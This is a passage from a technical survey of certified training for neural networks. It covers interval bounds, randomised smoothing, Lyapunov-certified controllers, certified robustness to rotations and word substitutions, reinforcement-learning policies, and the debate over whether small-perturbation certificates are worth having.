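Training computation is not the main obstacle to using larger networks, because IBP needs only about twice the computation and less than twice the memory of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues trained a CNN7 with IBP in 3.3 hours on one GPU, compared with 7.8 hours for PGD and 10 hours for MTL-IBP.

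Verification takes much longer. Verifying the same networks took 36 hours for IBP and 75 hours for MTL-IBP. The verifier has to split on unstable ReLUs, which made up 1.5% to 3.4% of the neurons in the MTL-IBP network. A wider network with the same share of unstable ReLUs has more of them to split on.

Larger images add to the computing time. De Palma reports up to about 4 days of training and 12 days of verification per network for ImageNet at 64×64 pixels. Certified accuracy on that dataset at a perturbation radius of 1/255 is only about 14%, even with distillation. Without distillation, SABR reached 12.39% and Exp-IBP 13.30%.

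### Proofs without intervals

Other kinds of provable robustness help to separate the accuracy lost by using interval bounds from the accuracy lost by requiring a proof. SortNet's layers make the network 1-Lipschitz in the l-infinity norm, so no logit can change by more than the largest change to any input value. If no input value changes by more than ε, a margin can fall by at most 2ε, so the network is provably robust at every image where each margin is above 2ε. Certifying an image takes one ordinary pass through the network, with no relaxation or branch and bound.

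Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The vote leads to a statement about robustness that holds with high probability, not with certainty. In its basic form, smoothing protects a ball measured by ordinary straight-line distance, whose radius is

σ × z(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that vote for the winning class, and z(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies.

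The table gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy. De Palma collected the SortNet and IBP figures from earlier papers and ran CC-IBP himself. The smoothing results are for Adaptive Randomised Smoothing, a 2024 method, as listed by Mao and colleagues. For each radius, the table uses the noise level that gave the highest certified accuracy.

| Benchmark | IBP | CC-IBP | SortNet | Smoothing |
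|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.06% / 56.18% | 79.51% / 63.50% | 67.72% / 56.94% | 65.47% / 51.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.94% / 34.97% | 54.46% / 35.42% | 54.84% / 40.39% | 39.86% / 14.57% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77% / 19.82% | 41.28% / 26.53% | 25.69% / 18.18% | – |
| ImageNet 64×64, 1/255 | 15.96% / 6.13% | 25.94% / 13.69% | 14.79% / 9.54% | – |

Smoothing does badly here because the corners of the l-infinity ball are far from the image. With 3,072 input values and a radius of 8/255, they lie at a straight-line distance of √3072 × 8/255 = 1.74. With σ = 0.25, a proof would need z(p) to be about 7, meaning that the network assigns no more than about two noisy copies in a trillion to another class. No practical sample can establish that, and the method certified 0% at that noise level. With σ = 1.5, it is enough for the network to assign 88% of the copies to the same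 class, but noise that strong on values between 0 and 1 hides most of the picture, and natural accuracy falls to 39.86%. Smoothing is much more effective for perturbations measured by straight-line distance, so these figures are a poor guide to its performance there.

SortNet, which uses a Lipschitz limit instead of intervals, is a more informative comparison. At 2/255, its natural and certified accuracies are within one point of plain IBP's. CC-IBP, which puts a small weight on interval bounds, is about 12 points ahead on natural accuracy and almost 7 on certified accuracy. Replacing intervals with a Lipschitz limit therefore brings no advantage at small radii.

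At 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 5 points higher than CC-IBP's, with about the same natural accuracy. That part of the shortfall in certified accuracy comes from ReLU networks and the way they are trained and verified, not from provable robustness itself. SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.39% is also only about two points below the 42.48% accuracy under attack of EDAC, the best adversarial training method in CTBENCH. The gap in natural accuracy is much larger, with 54.84% for SortNet and 78.95% for EDAC. SortNet and CC-IBP obtain proofs in very different ways, but both are about 24 points below adversarial training on unperturbed images.

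No theorem shows that this gap must exist, and neither family has been combined with every technique that helps the other. De Palma notes that additional generated training images improve SortNet at 8/255, and leaves distilling an attack-trained teacher into a Lipschitz network to future work.

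## What happens when the requirement is not a small change to an input?

Interval bounds and CROWN work for any box of inputs, where each input value has its own lower and upper limit. The small ball around a photograph is one such box. The output condition must be expressed as a number that has to stay positive and that the verifier can bound. In principle, this covers many requirements, from the stability of a drone to robustness to changes in the wording of a film review, but certified training has worked best when only a few quantities vary.

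### Conditions that a bound can express

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to specify compound conditions for the verifier α,β-CROWN. To prove "A and B", the verifier proves each part separately. Image robustness already has this form, since in a ten-class network the correct class must have a positive margin over each of the other nine. A training loss can add up the violations or take the largest. If the network violates A by 0.3 and B by 0.1, the sum gives a loss of 0.4 and the maximum gives 0.3. Either loss reaches 0 only when both conditions hold.

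A requirement of the form "A or B" is harder to verify, because some inputs may satisfy only A and others only B. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1 and the requirement is "x > −0.1 or x < 0.1". Every x meets it, but neither part holds over the whole interval, so a verifier that checks each part separately fails. If the verifier splits the interval at 0, the first part holds on the right half and the second on the left half. A training loss for "A or B" uses the smaller of the two violations, so the gradient comes only from the part that is closer to holding.

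"If A, then B" means the same as "not A, or B". This lets a verifier that accepts only boxes handle other shapes. To prove a condition for every point in a circle, one draws a square around the circle and proves that each point of the square either lies outside the circle or meets the condition.

Some requirements compare two runs of the same network, for example that any two nearby inputs must give nearly the same output. The verifier then has to cover pairs of inputs, which doubles the number of input values, and bounding each run separately gives results too loose to be useful. If a network returns its input x unchanged, with x between −1 and 1 and a second input at most 0.1 away, the outputs differ by at most 0.1, but separate bounds allow a difference of 2.1. Li and colleagues treat the first input and the difference between the two inputs as one larger input and put both runs into a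 single computation, so that linear bounds can cancel the terms the runs share.

Another approach is to limit how fast the network's outputs can change. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) builds on a training method by Leino and colleagues that estimates these limits, called Lipschitz constants, during training. The certifier computes the constants once and then checks each of the network's answers against them. A classifier that uses more than one class still can't be robust everywhere, because inputs next to the boundary between classes are never robust.

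### A controller that must bring a system to rest

The most complete attempt to train for a different kind of requirement concerns control. A controller reads the state of a machine, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and chooses a force. The requirement is that the machine returns to a resting state, called the equilibrium, from any starting state in some region.

The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which gives each state a number that behaves like energy: 0 at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train the controller together with V and call their method CT-BaB. (Zhouxing Shi had earlier shortened the warm-up of interval training.) The condition applies to a box B of states chosen in advance:

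if x is in B and V(x) < ρ, then V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) and the next state is in B.

The certified region consists of the states in B with V below the threshold ρ. Proving the single-step condition throughout this region also covers all later steps, because each next state is again in the region. V therefore shrinks by at least the fraction κ at every step. With κ = 0.1, it falls below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps.

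The bounds have to cover every state in B, which is far larger than the ball around an image. Proving the condition only around sampled states would not be enough, because the machine's dynamics can take it into the gaps between them. If V does not decrease in one of those gaps, the machine can get stuck there or leave the region.

Suppose a system has one state value, x, which would grow by 20% in each step if left alone. The controller applies a force of −0.7x, so the next state is 0.5x. Let V(x) = x² and κ = 0.1. The condition is then 0.25x² ≤ 0.9x², which is true everywhere. But over the box from 0 to 1, interval bounds put the left side as high as 0.25 and the right side as low as 0, so the proof fails. Over the box from 0.5 to 1, these bounds are 0.25 and 0.225, and the proof narrowly fails. It succeeds on the boxes from 0.5 to 0.75 and from 0.75 to 1.

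The range from 0.25 to 0.5 needs the same treatment, and so does each smaller range towards 0. The box that touches 0 always fails because the lowest value of V in it is 0, so Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance, which is one millionth in their example code. With that tolerance, 18 boxes on each side of 0 are enough to prove the condition from −1 to 1, but the proof then shows only that the state ends up within about 0.003 of 0.

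A better controller needs fewer boxes. If it brings the next state to 0.3x, interval bounds prove the requirement for the whole range from 0.5 to 1 at once. Training on the bounds pushes the network toward this controller, but training on individual states does not, because neither controller violates the requirement at any of them.

### Splitting the region during training

CT-BaB starts with a grid of 12,000 to 58,000 boxes that covers B and uses these boxes as training examples. After each pass through the data, it halves every box whose bound does not yet prove the condition. It tries cutting the box along each state dimension and keeps the cut whose two halves have the lowest total loss. This leaves many small boxes where the condition is hard to prove and a few large ones elsewhere.

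The violation at a state x is

min( ρ − V(x), D(x) + E(x) ),

where D is the amount by which V(next state) exceeds (1 − κ) V(x), E is the distance by which the next state leaves B, and both are 0 if there is no such excess. The minimum expresses the "or": either the state lies outside the certified region, or both D and E must be 0. The loss for a box is

ReLU(U + 0.0001) + 0.0001 × ReLU(A + 0.0001).

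U is a sound upper bound on the violation anywhere in the box, and CT-BaB computes it the same way CROWN-IBP does. A is the violation at the worst state that a ten-step PGD attack finds in the box. The attack helps training remove real counterexamples quickly, but its weight in the loss is small.

A third term keeps the certified region from vanishing. Without it, training could make V larger than ρ almost everywhere, and the condition would hold because it applied to almost no states. CT-BaB draws random states from B and, whenever too few lie in the region, adds a penalty for those outside it.

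After training, α,β-CROWN proves the condition over all of B by branch and bound, splitting the state values rather than the ReLUs. It can start from the boxes that training produced. For most systems this only saves time, but on the largest one the verifier took 0.8 hours with those boxes and had not finished after 12 hours without them.

### Pendulums and drones

The best earlier results come from counterexample-guided training, which searches for states that break the condition and corrects these violations in the next round of training. The table gives the volumes of the certified regions, which are comparable only within a row. The share column gives the volume of CT-BaB's region divided by the volume of B.

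| System | State values | Earlier region | CT-BaB region | Share of B | Earlier proof time | CT-BaB proof time | Pieces the verifier examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 239 | 505 | 88% | 33 s | 1.8 s | 12 |
| Vehicle following a path, strong steering | 2 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 58% | 39 s | 3.0 s | 60,079 |
| Pendulum, partial sensing | 4 | 6.26 | 12.2 | 52% | 94 s | 5.3 s | 134,187 |
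| Pole on a cart | 4 | 0.037 | 1.35 | 8% | 2.2 min | 2.7 s | 17,940 |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | – | 47.0 | 0.9% | – | 16 s | 41 million |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 3.29 | 54.4 | 1.0% | 1.1 h | 49 s | 154 million |
| Quadrotor, partial sensing | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 2.7 billion |

With partial sensing, the controller receives only some measurements, and a second small network estimates the rest. The estimation errors then count as additional state values.

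CT-BaB certified a larger region in less verification time wherever an earlier result existed, though training took longer in several cases. For the quadrotor with six state values, CT-BaB took 1.51 hours for training and verification together, compared with 1.24 hours for the earlier method, but it certified a region 16 times as large. With eight state values, the total fell from 9 hours to 2.8.

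The right-hand column shows that the problem gets harder as the number of state values grows. If each state value needs ten pieces, two values need 100 boxes and eight need 100 million. CT-BaB needs fewer boxes than a uniform grid because it splits only where necessary, but its training set for the largest system still grew from 44,032 boxes to 20 million, and 6% of these were unproved when training ended. The certified share of B also falls steeply. The shares are only roughly comparable because the boxes differ between systems, but Shi and colleagues also had to lower their target share, from between 60% and 90% on the smallest systems to 10% on the larger ones. They suggest splitting on internal neurons for larger systems, as verifiers for image networks do.

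The networks are tiny, and the controllers have only eight neurons in each hidden layer, so most of the difficulty comes from the size of the region.

The proofs also assume that the equations of motion are exactly right. Li and colleagues show how to add bounded disturbances such as wind, which become further inputs to split. Mulagaleti and Bemporad (2025), in *Learning Quasi-LPV Models and Robust Control Invariant Sets with Reduced Conservativeness*, learn the equations from measurements. Their model blends several linear systems, with weights from small neural networks. Training also rewards a large set of states in which some controller can keep the model indefinitely. Bound propagation gives the smallest weight each linear system can receive inside the set. This excludes the extreme blends that an earlier version had to allow for, so the set can be larger. They estimate the range of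 modelling errors from recorded data and then widen it, and the guarantee holds for the real machine only if that range is wide enough.

### Rotated images

A rotation has one degree of freedom, the angle, but it changes nearly every pixel. When an MNIST digit turns by up to 30 degrees, a pixel near the edge can receive ink from seven pixels away. One box around all the rotated images would let each such pixel range from black to white independently of its neighbours, and no classifier could be robust on it. **A set can be simple to describe and still be far too large for a single box.**

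Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, get around this by splitting the angle and leaving the pixels alone. Their method, Certified Geometric Training (CGT), works as follows for each batch of images:

1. Draw a random angle from the permitted range and a narrow interval around it.
2. Compute the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes within that interval.
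3. Run IBP on the resulting box and mix its verified loss with the ordinary loss at the drawn angle.

Each training step covers only a small part of the range, but the parts are drawn at random, so training as a whole covers all of it. For the proof, the verifier divides the full range into many narrow intervals and proves each one. Step 2 was the slow part of earlier verifiers. Yang and colleagues noticed that most of its computation depends on the angle and the image size but not on the image itself, so that part can be done once for a whole batch.

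| Data set and network | Permitted change | Natural | Certified | Proof time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | rotation up to 30° | 99.1% | 94.2% | 0.00045 s |
| MNIST, small network | shift up to 2 pixels each way | 99.2% | 89.8% | 0.009 s |
| CIFAR-10, small network | rotation up to 10° | 80.5% | 63.2% | 0.47 s |
| CIFAR-10, small network | slight scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness together | 71.3% | 42.3% | 2.7 s |
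| Tiny ImageNet, CNN7 | rotation up to 5° | 26.0% | 13.1% | 0.29 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, wide residual network | rotation up to 5° | 32.2% | 17.4% | 1.0 s |

The best earlier approach trained networks against attacks and used a more precise but much slower verifier, which could check only 100 images. For the MNIST rotation, this approach certified 86% of those images, while CGT certified 94.2% of the full test set. For the CIFAR-10 rotation, both approaches certified 65% of the same 100 images, but the natural accuracy of CGT's network was 9 percentage points higher.

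Verifying four small changes at once, with only 1% scaling and one degree of rotation, took almost six times as long as verifying a rotation of 10 degrees, because combining transformations multiplies the number of intervals. Training for such requirements also lowers accuracy. The CNN7 trained for rotations of 5 degrees classifies 26% of Tiny ImageNet images correctly, compared with about 48% for ordinary training in CTBENCH. That network has no guarantee for shearing, scaling or pixel noise, each of which would need its own term in the loss.

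In one experiment, certified training improved accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained a network to predict a steering angle from a photograph of the road, and asked how far the prediction could move when the image rotates by up to 2 degrees. The output is a number rather than a class, so their loss pulls both the lower and upper bounds towards the true angle.

| Training | Average error | Average width of the certified range |
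|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.07° | 180° |
| Ordinary with dropout | 4.85° | 178° |
| CGT | 5.36° | 5.43° |

A width of 180 degrees is uninformative, since the network can only output angles in that range. CGT narrowed the width to 5.43 degrees and had a lower error than ordinary training. Yang and colleagues explain that ordinary training overfits on this task and that the interval bounds act as a regulariser. Dropout, a standard regulariser that switches off random neurons during training, gave an even lower error but no useful bounds.

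Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) showed in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* that randomised smoothing can also certify rotations. Rotating an image twice gives slightly different pixels from rotating it once by the combined angle, because each rotation interpolates between pixels. They therefore had to bound the interpolation error separately, and their three defences give guarantees of different strength.

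### Replaced words and transformers

A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding. For a classifier that judges whether a film review is positive, a natural requirement is that the verdict stays the same when someone replaces words with synonyms. A 100-word review with five synonyms for each word has about 10^78 versions, which is too many to test.

Interval training encloses the embeddings of a word and its synonyms in a box and passes the boxes for all the words through the network. For a word with five synonyms, the smallest such box in a space with hundreds of dimensions is mostly space that corresponds to no real word, and every replaceable word adds another box. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) reports that interval training works for up to two replaced words and that its performance drops sharply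 beyond that. Although each replacement is small, longer texts allow more of them, and the combined set of inputs becomes too large for the bounds to handle.

The same paper proposes growth bound matrices instead, which limit how much each output can change for a given change in each input value. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) adds limits on how fast the slopes change, and penalises both kinds of limit during training. If a function of one variable has slope 0.2 at the original word and its slope changes at a rate of at most 0.5, then moving the input by 1 changes the output by at most 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45. Across its benchmarks, *S-GBT* reports certified accuracy up to 23.4% higher than that of earlier methods, though the typical gain may be smaller. It also reports competitive accuracy on unchanged text.

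Replacing words with synonyms is also only one way to alter a text. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) measures changes by the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced. An insertion shifts every later character by one place, so a box with separate limits for each position describes it badly.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, add **operations that need relaxations of their own**. A ReLU network multiplies its varying quantities only by fixed weights. In a transformer, the attention mechanism scores how relevant one word is to another by multiplying two vectors that both depend on the input. Linear bounds on a product x·y exist, and Li and colleagues give them. One of the two lower bounds is

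x·y ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y,

where l_x and l_y are the lowest values of x and y. At the centre of the box this bound is too low by a quarter of the product of the two interval widths. An attention score may sum 64 such products. If every factor ranges over an interval of width 1, the bound on the score is 16 too low at the centre, or 2 after the usual division by √64. The next operation, the softmax, takes the exponential of the score, which turns an error of 2 into a factor of about 7. Many layers follow.

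α,β-CROWN supports matrix products and the softmax, so it can compute a sound bound for a small transformer. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) shows that certifying attention is still an active subject of research. For larger language models researchers often turn to smoothing, which needs no bounds on internal layers. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies it against backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a model. As of October 2026 there seems to be no published case of a language model of commercial size trained on verifier bounds.

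Interval training has spread more easily to other kinds of model when the requirement stayed the same. In *Quantum Interval Bound Propagation for Certified Training of Quantum Neural Networks*, Andrews, Kim and Mishra apply it to small quantum circuits that classify images. They keep separate intervals for the real and imaginary parts of each amplitude. The final measurement squares these parts, which is another non-linear step with its own interval rule. The specification is still a ball of radius ε around an image.

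### Policies that act on noisy observations

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its policy is the rule that picks an action based on what the agent observes. Many agents use a Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action, and take the action with the highest estimate. Sensor noise can change which action the agent takes, much as a perturbation can change the class a network predicts for an image.

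*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) formalizes the problem in which an adversary may alter the agent's observations within a set limit while the environment continues from its true state. According to *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022), the training method RADIAL computes IBP bounds on the estimate for each action and widens the gap between the lower bound for the chosen action and the upper bounds for all others. Bounding each output separately gives looser bounds than merging the last layer with the margin, as Gowal and colleagues did.

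A proof for one observation guarantees one action, but the reward depends on a sequence of actions. If a policy is provably stable at 99% of the states it meets and the exceptions are spread at random, an episode of 1,000 steps has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of containing no exceptions. The 2022 paper therefore treats a large certified radius and a high worst-case reward as separate aims. The Lyapunov condition avoids the problem because it covers every state in the region and requires the next state to stay there, so the guarantee also applies at the next step.

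*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) restates the result that, when observations are perturbed, there may be no optimal policy among those that ignore the past. A policy may need to remember earlier observations to work out the true state, and a certificate for a single observation does not account for memory.

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) tested RADIAL and a related certified method against perturbations along sensitive directions that do not depend on the particular policy, and argued that the usual definition of robustness is too narrow. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists certified output bounds among the tools for robust policies.

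Bounded sensor error is a realistic set of input changes for some devices. In *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) train a radio to choose its frequency, power and signal coding under jamming, when its measurements of the jamming power are off by a limited amount. One version trains against PGD attacks. Another narrows the ranges of the estimates until the best action's range no longer overlaps with those of the other actions. In simulation, the second version's choices stayed completely stable within the error limit, while the first version's fluctuated a little. Zhao and colleagues also report 93% more data throughput, but that gain comes from making decisions on two timescales instead of one, and they have not tested the system on a real radio.

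### Aircraft rules and pedestrians

The rules for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which Katz and colleagues verified with Reluplex, suit certified training because engineers state them over ranges of five quantities, such as the distance between the two aircraft and their speeds. The "clear of conflict" rule for distant aircraft consists of a five-dimensional box of inputs and a list of margins that must be positive, so a training program could treat the box as one very large example and split it. Splitting each side into ten pieces makes 100,000 boxes, far fewer than CT-BaB handled for the quadrotor.

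The conflict with accuracy would appear at the edges of such a box. Suppose the rule requires "clear of conflict" from 10 kilometres outwards, but the training data give a turn as the correct advice at 9.9 kilometres. The network's output has to change within 100 metres, and interval training favours networks whose outputs change slowly. Training on the rule alone could move this change inwards, which would satisfy the rule but delay the warning. Anyone who adds a rule therefore has to measure how it affects the advice just outside the box.

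Many of the most important requirements have no agreed set of inputs. For example, a verifier cannot check "detect every pedestrian" because no formula separates the camera images that contain a pedestrian from those that do not. If there were one, nobody would need to train a network for the task. Engineers can write down substitutes, such as all rotations up to 2 degrees of a particular photograph of a pedestrian, but that set leaves out pedestrians in other clothes, half hidden behind a van or lit from another side. A second network could generate images of pedestrians, and a verifier could then check a box of that network's inputs, but the proof would only cover images that network can generate. Better bounds and faster verifiers help with the other obstacles but not with this one.

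### Is a certificate for small perturbations worth having?

Most certified training still targets the l-infinity ball because other requirements are hard to write down or prove. Researchers disagree about how useful this is. An attacker who can put a sticker on a road sign has no reason to keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value, and most failures in ordinary use don't involve attackers.

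Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, and they name three gaps. The first is what they call detection without distinction. One way to understand this is that when a system fails to certify an incoming image, the failure shows only that some nearby image would get another class. That is true of both an attacked image and an unaltered one near a decision boundary, so the operator cannot tell which has arrived. The second gap is that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes. The third is that people who read "guaranteed" may trust a system with things the guarantee does not cover. Cullen and colleagues call on researchers to improve the field rather than abandon it.

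Two years earlier, *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) had defended the practice. The ℓp norms, which include l-infinity, are ways to measure the size of a change. The paper calls robustness to small changes measured this way a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. This is a good argument for keeping the requirement, because a classifier that fails under an invisible change is hard to trust under a visible one. But it does not show that meeting the requirement protects against anything else, and certified accuracy was a poor guide to performance in the corruption tests by Mao and colleagues.

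Certification does end the cycle in which each new defence falls to the next attack, as its proponents also argue, but only for the specified set and provided that the verifier and the deployed arithmetic are sound. Attackers can still move to a different set.

Its boldest claim is that accuracy, robustness and certifiability may not fundamentally conflict. No theorem contradicts this for the usual radii, and the steering network of Yang and colleagues made smaller errors with certified training than with ordinary training. But on the CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks, certified networks still lose a good deal of natural accuracy, and anyone who chooses one today has to accept that loss, whether or not it is necessary.
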